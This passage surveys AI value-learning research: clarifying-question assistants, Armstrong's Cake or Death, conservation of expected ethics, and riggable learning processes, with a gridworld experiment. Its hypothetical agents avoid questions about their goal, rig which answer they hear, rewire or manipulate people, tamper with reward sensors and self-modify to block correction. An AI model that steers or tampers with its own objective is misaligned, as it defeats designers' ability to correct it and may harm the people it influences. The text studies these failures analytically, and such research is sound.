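In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built AI assistants that use the extended inequality to decide when to ask a user a question. A language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, the model goes through the possible answers, revises its probabilities for each one, and estimates how good its best act would then be. The value of the question is the average of these estimates minus the value of acting at once. The assistant subtracts a fixed penalty for taking the user's time, asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts.

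They tested this on several tasks, including a mixture of guessing an animal, where a correct answer earns 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it earns 10. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the assistant earned 14.14. The best competing method, which asked until the model's confidence reached a threshold, earned 11.49 even after the researchers had tuned the threshold. Across all the tasks and costs, the value-of-information method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Results with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same mixture show where it struggles:

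| Cost per question | Utility when asking by value of information | Utility of the best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | -0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities should not expect to do worse than that, because it asks only when it expects a net benefit. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases, where mistakes matter more.

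Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar assistant on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Their assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Their assistant also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked, but this difference does not show that extra answers do harm, because the two also differed in how they tracked the user's possible preferences.

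In a second test, the assistants answered ambiguous questions. When the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent were about as accurate as the new assistant, one of them slightly more so. But with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of those questions presumably resembled the 55% accurate test in the first worked example, which shifts the agent's opinion without changing what it should do. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the new assistant asked fewer questions, because answering had become another way to get information. Its main weakness is that it looks only one question ahead, so it could miss pairs of questions that are valuable only together, like Houlding's.

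Models do not seem to reason this way unless someone builds the calculation in. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when given more reasoning effort. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. In each task, a simulated human operator knew facts missing from the records. Many of the facts that affected the best plan were paired with another that sounded equally important but did not affect it. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline does not.

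The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when Tang and colleagues told them everything at the start. Only 9% of the hidden facts concerned what the plan should aim for, so this is mainly evidence about how well models choose questions in general. Some facts mattered only in combination. For example, a limit of 25 minutes per ride made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but did to one that knew all the other hidden facts.

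In these tests, an assistant has no reason to avoid a useful question except the burden of asking it. The simulated person's wishes are set before the conversation starts, and the researchers score the assistant against those wishes whatever it asks.

### Answers that reveal and answers that set

Houlding makes the same assumption explicitly. The shopper cannot choose which fruit she truly prefers, and her true preferences stay the same while she learns about them. Eating a banana reveals the parameter in her utility function without changing it.

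The difference matters for the housekeeping machine when it knows that the wife would say "tidy" and the husband would say "leave them". Suppose there is a settled fact about what the couple want as a household, and that knowing both replies still leaves the machine 50% confident that they want it to tidy. Hearing either reply would tell it nothing new, so asking either question has zero value. The machine cleans the kitchen, with an expected value of 6.

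Now suppose the designers have decided that the correct objective is whatever the first person asked says it is. If the machine asks the wife, tidying becomes correct and the machine can get 10. If it asks the husband, leaving the papers alone becomes correct, and the best it can do is clean the kitchen for 6. It prefers to ask the wife by 4, although neither of them would tell it anything it doesn't already know. The extended inequality does not apply here because it needs the same P(θ) in both lines, and the probability that tidying is correct is 1 if the machine asks the wife and 0 if it asks the husband.

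A rule that lets answers set the objective is sometimes right. A manager's instruction can make a task the right one to do because she has the authority to assign it, and the couple may have no view about the papers until someone asks. An observer can't tell from the wife's answer whether it sets the objective or reveals it, since she says "tidy" in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to ask what the correct objective would have been if the machine had asked someone else, or nobody. If it would have been the same, the answer only revealed it. AI researchers call a learning process uninfluenceable if this always holds. Many real answers probably do both to some degree. The wife may partly remember that she dislikes clutter and partly make up her mind as she speaks, and the machine could then gain by choosing when and how to ask her.

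## Why would an agent refuse to ask what its goal is?

An agent may refuse to ask what its goal is if it expects the answer to commit it to a goal that is harder to achieve. The standard example is Cake or Death, a thought experiment that Armstrong based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard (*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, 2015). An AI agent thinks it is equally likely that it should bake cakes for people or kill them. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which is right, and the answer will settle the question.

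Each cake is worth 1 if baking is the right goal and nothing if killing is, while each death has the reverse values. An agent that acts without asking will cause three deaths, because their expected value is 1.5, against 0.5 for a cake.

### Agents that learn what to value

The agent in this example is of a kind that Dewey (2011) proposed in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey started from another of I. J. Good's ideas, that very intelligent machines might repeatedly improve themselves, so our future would depend on their goals. Dewey argued that machines built to maximize a reward would often work against people, because that goal does not match human goals. Dewey's alternative was a value-learning agent whose designers tell it what counts as evidence about the correct utility function.

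The trouble comes from what the designers count as evidence. Armstrong has the agent choose the action with the highest value according to this formula, in which a world is a full account of what happens, including what the agent asks and hears:

> Value of an action: the sum over worlds w of P(w given the action) × [ the sum over utility functions u of P(u is correct in w) × u(w) ]

The designers' rule sets the probability that each utility function is correct in each world, so "correct" has no deep moral meaning here. Armstrong's earlier blog post *Cake, or death!* gives the example of a rule that makes it 99% certain that murder is bad in a world where every programmer the agent asks says so. The formula also allows a rule under which the correct function depends on whether the agent asks.

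### Scoring the future by present values

The naive version of Cake or Death changes the formula slightly. The agent uses the probability that u is correct given what it knows now and the action it is considering, instead of the probability that u is correct in each world. That probability is 0.5 for both cake and death, because the agent can't tell what the programmer will say. It therefore values a cake at only 0.5 even in the world where the programmer has just said that cake is right. Armstrong describes this substitution as common, and says that Dewey's paper mixes the two approaches because it doesn't distinguish between worlds the agent can't tell apart.

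| What happens | Value by the agent's present even split | Value by the objective correct in that world |
|---|---|---|
| It asks, hears "cake" and bakes one cake | 0.5 | 1 |
| It asks, hears "death" and causes three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average if it asks | 1 | 2 |
| It does not ask and causes three deaths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent does not ask because, by its present values, it expects 1 from asking and 1.5 from not asking. If it heard "cake", it would bake one, which it now regards as a wasted chance to cause three deaths. If each outcome is instead scored by the objective that is correct in that case, the value of asking rises to 2, so the agent asks.

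A naive agent can never gain by asking a question that is purely about its goal. The answer does not change how its present values rank the available actions, so at best its later self will do what it would have done without asking. If the answer is unwelcome, its later self will act on it, even though the present agent would prefer to ignore it.

The agent may also do something worse than refuse to ask. Everitt and Hutter (2016) warn in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that an agent which always maximizes its current average of the candidate utility functions would try to avoid learning, and might even modify itself to remove its ability to learn. A theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that an agent will not change its utility function if it takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges the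 future by its current utility function. This is reassuring if the function is a good one, but a serious fault if the designers meant the agent to revise it.

The problem disappears when the scoring is correct and there is a settled fact about which objective is right. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, used a version of Cake or Death in which the "true" utility function is hidden from the agent and asking reveals it. The rewards are the same as Armstrong's, and the best policy is to ask first. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that this makes killing three people the morally best act in one of the two possible states. They are right, but their objection is to the list of candidate objectives, and asking is still the best way to choose from that list.

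### Foreseeing the answer and still not asking

Correct scoring is not enough if the agent's choices affect which objective is correct. In Armstrong's sophisticated version, the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake" if it asks. But under its learning rule, only hearing an answer changes the probabilities of the objectives, so cake and death stay at 0.5 each unless it asks.

If the agent asks, it will hear "cake", bake one and get 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5 because killing still has an even chance of being the right goal. So it doesn't ask. The agent is right to judge each outcome by the objectives that hold in that outcome, but not asking lets it choose an outcome in which killing keeps its even chance. A simulated agent in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) similarly avoids asking either of two parents, although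 it can foresee the answer.

The agent's attitude to the question depends on which option is easier. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would accept any loss below 1.5 to get someone to say "cake". Armstrong notes that it could sacrifice things that matter a great deal to people.

### Why beliefs about facts cannot work this way

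If you are certain that a reliable thermometer would show that the oven is hot, you should already be certain that the oven is hot. You can't stay uncertain by not looking at the thermometer.

This follows from conditionalization. Let h be a hypothesis and o a possible observation. After looking, the agent's probability for h will be P(h given o) if it sees o, and P(h given not-o) if it doesn't. Its expected later probability is the average of the two:

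> P(h given o) × P(o) + P(h given not-o) × P(not-o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h)

This result is usually called conservation of expected evidence. Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. For example, if an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and has a 10% chance of raising it to 0.95, the probability must fall to an average of 0.45 the other 90% of the time. If the agent is certain to observe o, its current probability for a hypothesis h, P(h), must already equal P(h given o). So an agent that is certain to hear "cake" and treats that answer as proof should already give cake a probability of 1.

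Armstrong's agent gives cake a probability of 1 of being the right objective if it asks and 0.5 if it does not. This puzzled some readers, because the agent updates by Bayesian rules throughout. Armstrong's *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* answers that conservation of expected evidence applies only to things that the agent's decisions do not affect. You cannot change your expected estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year, but if you were powerful enough, you could change your estimate for next year by destroying some. Under the agent's learning rule, the correct objective is like the number of pulsars next year, because it depends on whether the agent chooses to ask. This violates the assumption of act-state independence in Good's theorem.

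The same post compares the agent to a child who wants a cookie, expects any parent to forbid it, and takes it without asking. Suppose the child values leaving the cookie at 0, taking it without having heard a "no" at 1, and taking it after a "no" at -1. These preferences are consistent, and the child maximizes expected utility by not asking. But "taking cookies is wrong only if I ask about it" is not the kind of moral rule we want the child to learn.

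Some readers doubted that the child's behaviour has much to do with learning values. One pointed out that parents punish a child less if they are unsure whether the child knew the rule. Another said that disobeying a direct order is often a separate offence. Both seem right about many real cases, and a child with either motive for not asking may already know that taking the cookie is wrong. But these explanations do not apply to Armstrong's agent, because it faces no punishment and nobody has authority over it except through its learning rule.

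A reader of *Cake, or death!* suggested that the problem seems to go away if each world specifies what would happen under every strategy the agent might choose. Even a world in which the agent never asks would then include the fact that the programmer would have said "cake" if asked. The designers could make the correct objective depend on that fact, which the agent could not change by refusing to ask.

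### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong proposes to require for values what probability theory guarantees for facts. For every utility function u and every action a:

> Expected later probability that u is correct, given a = present probability that u is correct

This condition is called conservation of expected ethics. If we repeat the derivation above with "u is correct" in place of h, but let the probabilities depend on the action a, we show only that the expected later probability equals P(u is correct given a). The condition also requires that probability to be the same for every action, which the designers have to ensure.

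The agent can still learn if its expected probability after asking must equal its current probability. If it has no idea what the programmer will say, asking will move the probability that cake is the goal from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, and the average remains 0.5. But if it knows that the programmer would say "cake", the expected probability after asking is 1, so the probability must be 1 already. The agent then bakes one cake whether or not it asks, and gets a utility of 1 either way. Armstrong's *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* restates this condition as a comparison between any two actions, so doing nothing is not a special case.

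Armstrong models the condition on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which is close to Skyrms's condition for trusting one's future opinions. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues for a version about desires, called Desire Reflection, which says that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. A reader of Armstrong's work identified conservation of expected ethics with a weak form of Desire Reflection.

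The condition is weak enough that an agent can satisfy it by ignoring every answer, since its probabilities then never change. Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* gives more alarming examples. An agent that thinks "cake" and "death" are equally likely answers could build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other. It could also have the robot find out what people are going to say and rewire them to say the opposite. The condition permits both plans because the expected probability of each objective stays at 0.5.

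### When the answer combines values and facts

An agent can also avoid a question even when the simple condition holds. Suppose the agent can make either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and will learn which before it acts. With no other information, it will make three of whichever is easier. That option has an even chance of being right, so the agent's expected value is 1.5.

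Suppose the agent knows that if it asks, a reliable source will say that the moral option is the hard one. Once it learns which option is hard, it will know that the right option is the one of which it can make only one. Asking is therefore worth 1, and the agent prefers not to ask. If it expected to hear that the moral option was the easy one, asking would be worth 3, and it would strongly prefer to ask.

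The simple condition does not detect this, because the message treats cake and death alike:

| Which option is easy | Probability that cake is right if the agent asks | Probability that cake is right if it does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0 | 0.5 |
| Death | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages match, but the rows do not. By not asking, the agent keeps an even chance that the easy option is right.

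*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* gives a version of this case in which an agent tries to produce either one cake or one death. The easy task always succeeds, and the hard one succeeds 10% of the time. Before the agent hears anything, its expected utility is 0.275. If it overhears that the moral task is the hard one, its expected utility is at most 0.1, even if it later learns everything else. The agent would therefore much rather have silenced the speaker.

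One reader replied that this is ordinary bad news. If someone you trust tells you an investment will pay little, you may be disappointed, but silencing her would not make it pay more. That is correct for an agent whose goal is a settled fact. If such an agent knows the source will say "hard", it already expects to make one unit of the hard option and get 1, so silence gains it nothing. If both answers are equally likely, asking is worth 2, the average of 3 and 1. Armstrong answered that the agents he is discussing do not follow a fixed utility function, so they lack this protection unless the designers add it.

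Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it must hold given any fact h:

> Expected later probability that u is correct, given h and a = present probability that u is correct, given h

Let h be the statement "death is the easy option". When h is true, an agent that asks will conclude that killing is not right, so the probability that killing is right, given h, must also be 0 if the agent does not ask. The same reasoning applies to cake if cake is the easy option. The agent will then produce one unit of the hard option whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to avoid the question. The simple condition is the special case in which h is trivially true.

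The stronger condition can also exclude the robots that rewire people. Let h be the statement that people would have said "cake" if left alone. Given h, asking honestly takes the probability of cake to 1, random rewiring leaves it at 0.5 on average, and reversing people's answers takes it to 0. These three values can't all equal the same present probability, so an agent that satisfied the condition could not learn from all three in this way.

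### Can anyone build such an agent?

When Armstrong published the stronger condition, no known design satisfied it. He suggested starting with rough probabilities for the objectives and the facts, then adjusting them until the equations held, but he did not know whether this would work in general or whether extreme values would distort the result. He also suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful, and that designers might need to limit which facts it covers.

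Some limit seems necessary. If h is "the programmer says 'cake'", the condition requires the agent to draw the same conclusion whether it asked honestly or forced the programmer to say it. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* avoids this by using only facts that are independent of the actions under comparison. But the agent then has to know which facts those are, which may be hard when they concern people it talks to. Armstrong felt this version was sufficient, but admitted to having felt the same about the simple condition.

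An agent that met the condition would want to learn its values only to make better decisions. If it could not affect the world, it would not care whether its values changed. Armstrong thought designers might want a new agent to look for its values more actively, but rewarding it for learning them would violate the condition. The agent might then avoid someone whose opinion would make it less sure of what it had already learned. For these reasons, he turned to a design that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its utility function.

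Everitt and Hutter later found a way to enforce a form of conservation in a restricted setting. Their agent uses a reward signal to learn which utility function is correct, but it can tamper with the sensor that receives the signal. In their chess example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a function that assigns -1 to losing, and 1/3 to one that assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. Without a constraint, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to read 1. An untampered sensor would give that reading only if the second function were correct, so the agent concludes that losing is right and gets a value of 1.

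The constraint allows an action only if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's probability for each sensor reading matches what its beliefs about the utility functions imply. The agent may not rig the sensor, because that would make a reading of 1 certain when those beliefs give it a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor has an expected value of -1/3, which is worse than the 0 from a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that every permitted action conserves expected ethics and that the constrained agent has no incentive to tamper. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the agent's initial probabilities for the utility functions agree with its predictions about honest rewards, and they left open how to find such probabilities reliably.

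Even if no action can violate conservation of expected ethics, the designers must still choose whose answers matter. In Armstrong's *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent can ask one of 100 people called Harry, who would all say "cake", or the only person called Gertrude, who would say "death". Before it asks, it also creates 1,000 new people and decides how many will be Harrys and how many Gertrudes. If one answer determines its objective, the agent can get whichever objective it prefers by choosing whom to ask. Conservation of expected ethics requires it to give cake the same probability no matter whom it plans to ask or create. A probability of 0.99, based on the people who already exist, would satisfy that requirement, but so would 0.5 or 0.01.

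## When can an agent steer what it learns about its goal, and what will it pay?

An agent can steer what it learns about its goal if its actions affect which objective it should expect to end up with. It then has a reason to act in ways that lead to an objective it can easily achieve. It may even choose an action that is worse than an available alternative according to every objective it is considering.

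Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg developed the general theory in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Designers usually have a system learn what people want in one stage and pursue it in another. The paper is about agents that do both at once, like the agent in Cake or Death. If such an agent learns from human feedback, it may gain by changing the feedback.

### Learning as a rule applied to histories

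A history lists the agent's actions and observations in order. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given the history. An environment determines how likely each observation is after each action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a probability for each one.

An objective R gives every complete history a score. A learning process ρ gives every objective a probability, which depends on the complete history h:

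> P(R given h, ρ)

This definition is broad enough to include rules that few people would call learning. For example, one agent might have to maximize the objective that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, while another might have to maximize whatever objective the envelope contains an hour from now. Both have a learning process in this sense, but the second agent can choose its own objective by writing the note itself.

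A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some assignment η of objectives to environments, possibly a probabilistic one, that produces it in this way:

> P(R given h, ρ) = the sum over environments μ of P(μ given h) × P(R given μ, η)

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. That is a settled fact, so Good's theorem holds.

A weaker condition concerns only what the agent can expect. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate objectives after history h, with each objective weighted by its probability. A learning process is unriggable if, at every point in the history, the following quantity is the same for every policy π:

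> The sum over complete histories h of P(h given the history so far and π) × e(h)

Unriggability is essentially conservation of expected ethics, extended from single actions to whole policies. A learning process without this property is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because conservation of expected evidence applies to the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in.

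### Banker or doctor?

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parents always give a definite answer, and the child adopts it as the correct objective. Banking is easier, so the child scores 10 if the banker objective is correct and 1 if the doctor objective is. The example ends with the child's question, so these scores do not depend on which parent the child asks.

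The same rule can be uninfluenceable, unriggable or riggable, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
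| The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing which parent to ask means choosing a career. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the career they both favour.

If the parents' answers are independent, the child has an even chance of each objective whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because no assignment η can produce the child's learning rule. In one environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" cannot tell this environment from the one in which both parents would say "banker". The rule makes the child certain of the banker objective, so η would have to make that objective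 correct in both environments. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", η would have to make the doctor objective correct in the environment where the parents disagree. But η cannot make both objectives certain in the same environment.

Ryan Carey, commenting on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), suggested that an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any individual, while an unriggable process is like one that has no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect. Similarly, asking the father instead of the mother changes "banker" to "doctor" in one environment and "doctor" to "banker" in another, and the changes cancel out.

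Extra information can easily make an unriggable process riggable. Suppose the parents' answers are independent, but the child overhears that the mother would say "banker". Asking her is now certain to lead to the banker objective, while asking the father still has only an even chance of doing so. The process is now riggable, although the rule for adopting answers is the same. If the child had known that the parents agree, overhearing the mother would have revealed the father's answer too, and the choice of parent still would not matter.

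To tell whether a process is riggable, designers need to know its rule, what the agent believes, and what the agent could find out before it asks people. A rule that is unriggable for an agent that cannot predict people's answers could be riggable for one that can.

### Steering without changing the average

An agent can abuse even an unriggable process. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black in chess. Normally, its objective is for its own side to win, but before the toss it can swap the objectives so that it will aim for its opponent to win.

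Each objective has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Suppose there are no draws, and the agent wins 60% of the games it tries to win and loses 95% of the games it tries to lose. Swapping the objectives raises its expected score from 0.6 to 0.95, so it swaps them and then loses on purpose.

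Unriggability limits how often each objective comes up, but not the circumstances in which it does. In an everyday example from Rohin Shah in the Alignment Newsletter, a student manipulates her teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. This makes her year much easier, but the process can still be unriggable if the numbers of early and late deadlines stay the same.

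The agent can also save effort by consulting a worse source. In *reward function learning the learning process*, a household robot can ask an adult or an infant whether it should cook or wash. The infant answers at random but is one square closer. If the robot adopts the first answer it gets and can't predict either person's answer, it expects the same mix of objectives whichever one it asks, so it asks the infant to shorten its walk.

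Armstrong's stronger version of conservation of expected ethics would rule out both this and rewiring people at random. An uninfluenceable learning process also avoids the problem, because it ties the objective to the environment, which includes what both of them would say.

### Does an unriggable agent learn about anything real?

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one. More exactly, for any unriggable process there is a set of environments, with probabilities that lead to the same predictions, and an uninfluenceable process that gives the same average objective after every history. An agent would behave the same way under either process.

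This sounds reassuring, but the objectives that make it work can be very strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, the proof constructs these:

| What the parents would say | Objective in that environment | Its value if banker is worth 10 and doctor is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor | 14.5 |
| One "banker", the other "doctor" | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor | 5.5 |
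| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker | -3.5 |

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child averages the first two objectives, because the father is equally likely to give either answer. The doctor terms cancel, leaving the banker objective, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. If the mother says "doctor", the average of -3.5 and 5.5 is 1. Both values are correct.

The negative weights mean that if both parents favour banking, success as a doctor counts against the child, though neither parent said it should. Another version works equally well but is no closer to anything the parents might want. It doubles the banker objective if both parents say "banker", doubles the doctor objective if both say "doctor", and makes everything worthless if they disagree.

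Sometimes the proof also needs impossible environments. Suppose the parents write down their answers, and the child chooses whose answer to follow and then sees both notes. The child learns which of the four original environments it is in, so there is no uncertainty left to average over. To restore the equivalence, Armstrong and colleagues add 12 environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. These environments balance one another, so the child's predictions stay the same. The chess example needs similar additions, in which the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent swaps its objectives.

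The converse is therefore of limited use to designers. An unriggable agent behaves as if it were discovering a fact, but the fact may be one that nobody intended it to learn, in a world that could not exist. To rule out the chess player's trick, designers would have to require the learning process to be uninfluenceable in the environments they consider possible.

An uninfluenceable learning process can still have the wrong target. *Reward function learning the learning process* points out that "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is just as uninfluenceable as "learn what the adult wants and do it". "Ask the infant" is also uninfluenceable if the infant's answer is already part of the environment.

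### Accepting a loss by every standard

So far, the child who knows that the parents disagree has lost nothing by choosing the mother. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, which applies under both objectives:

| | Score by the banker objective | Score by the doctor objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

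Asking the father scores 1 point higher under either objective. But asking the mother makes the banker objective correct, for a score of 9, while asking the father makes the doctor objective correct, for a score of 1. The child therefore asks the mother, and would do so as long as the penalty for asking her was below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues say a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to score higher on every objective the agent might learn. In Shah's example, a student should start a project today whatever the deadline is, but she spends the day manipulating her teacher into setting a later one.

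The child's choice is consistent, because it maximizes a single objective that gives 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. But the designers meant the banker and doctor objectives to be rival hypotheses about what is right, and neither hypothesis justifies accepting a loss to ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues note that the combined objective alone does not show whether the learning process is riggable, so the agent's behavior may not show it either.

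They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the objectives but keeps the rule for which histories lead to which objectives. It must also preserve mixtures, so that an even mixture of two objectives becomes an even mixture of their replacements.

The proof uses the fact that a riggable process must, at some point, offer two actions that lead to different expected objectives. For the child, these are asking the mother and asking the father. Let the new banker objective give 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and let the new doctor objective give -1 and 0. Asking the father scores 1 higher under both objectives. But asking the mother selects the banker objective, which gives the child 1, and asking the father selects the doctor objective, which gives 0,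 so the child asks the mother. The general proof builds the same pattern at the last point in the history where the agent can still rig the process.

The theorem shows that a riggable process does not by itself prevent an agent from sacrificing reward with certainty. Whether the agent does so depends on the particular objectives and what the available actions do. For example, when there is no penalty for asking the mother, the child has a riggable process but sacrifices nothing. An unriggable process does prevent an agent from sacrificing reward with certainty, but it does not stop the chess player from making the swap, because the swap is not certain to be worse according to both objectives.

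The words "with certainty" matter here, because a sensible agent may choose a policy that looks worse on average by every objective. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, which uses "biased" to mean riggable, describes an agent that finds out which of two objectives is correct and then concentrates on it. Suppose this policy scores 1 by the correct objective and -2 by the other, while doing nothing scores 0 by both. If the objectives are equally likely to be correct, the policy averages -0.5 by each. But the agent always scores 1 by the objective that turns out to be correct, so it is right to investigate.

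A reader of that post gave a more concrete example of a guaranteed loss. An agent can ask a person whether to give them heroin, or simply give it to them. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving heroin is worth -1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better under both conclusions, but the agent gives the person heroin because it would then value its action at 5, whereas if it asked, it would value its action at 1.

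The reader suggested that the agent could choose each action using its current estimate of the objective and update the estimate only afterwards. If it considers both conclusions equally likely, asking is worth 4 and giving heroin is worth 2, so it would ask. Someone objected that the estimate depends on the agent's past actions. Such an agent would also have no reason to ask questions purely about its goal, as in the naive version of Cake or Death.

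An agent with a riggable learning process may also change its goal to suit what it has already done. In *reward function learning the learning process*, a robot can pull a lever to set its objective to cooking or washing. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas, then walk to the lever and select cooking. The walk produces no more food, but it lets the robot make the pizzas count toward its objective. If the learning process were unriggable, the robot could not raise the expected value of its past work in this way.

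### How common is riggable learning?

Learning from people is usually riggable, because an agent's actions affect what people tell it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers may want to correct the agent later, but allowing this would give it a reason to influence the corrections. To avoid that, they would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. *reward function learning the learning process* suggests that a small amount of rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other benefits. That seems reasonable if designers can limit how much the agent gains from rigging, though this may be harder when the agent has more ways to affect people.

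This can happen even when the correct objective is unambiguous. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah imagines that Alice prefers apples to bananas, and that a robot infers her preference from what she eats. Apples are easier for the robot to grip, so it throws the bananas away, leaves her only an apple to eat, and infers that she likes apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it even if she preferred bananas. Shah traces the problem to training the robot's behaviour while leaving its inference rule fixed, so that the robot learns to exploit the rule's flaws.

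Reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that supplies its reward, is a closely related idea. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give the example of an agent that should learn whether to collect rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. They count this as tampering because it breaks the conditions under which the user expected the reward function to match the intended one.

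Armstrong and colleagues compare riggability to an incentive to tamper with feedback, and Armstrong shows how to translate between the two theories. In ordinary cases, though, the two ideas differ. If the parents told the child to ask whichever of them it liked, asking the mother might not count as tampering, because it would break no condition they had relied on, but the child would still be choosing its own objective. A ban on interfering with people or equipment would therefore not stop an agent from rigging its goal by choosing among permitted questions.

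### A small world with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the parent example in a simulation. The agent moves on a four-by-three grid, with the father one square west of its starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money one square north of the start is worth 10 under the banker objective, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 under the doctor objective. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 under both objectives. The simulation ends if the agent collects either item or walks into a wall.

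The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its objective. If it asks neither parent, each objective keeps a probability of one half. Armstrong and colleagues compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose objective is whatever the mother would say if the agent followed a fixed policy of walking straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as correct when they scored both agents.

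Both agents learned by Q-learning, a method that uses trial and error to estimate the value of each action in each situation. There were only 36 situations, made up of 12 squares and three possible opinions about the objective: certainly banker, certainly doctor, or an even split. The agents took a random exploratory action 10% of the time, and each attempt lasted at most ten moves. Armstrong and colleagues ran the learning 1,000 times for each setup. The best policies had these values:

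| What the parents would say | Standard agent's policy | Its score by its own measure | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
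| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one move. The standard agent can predict her answer just as well, but it gives the banker objective a probability of only one half until it hears her say so. Visiting her and returning to the money takes five moves instead of one, which lowers its score by 0.4 under either objective. By its own measure, though, it scores 9.5 if it visits her first and 4.9 if it takes the money without asking, so the visit would be worthwhile even with an extra penalty of up to 4.6. Under Good's theorem, her answer would have no value because it gives the agent no new information.

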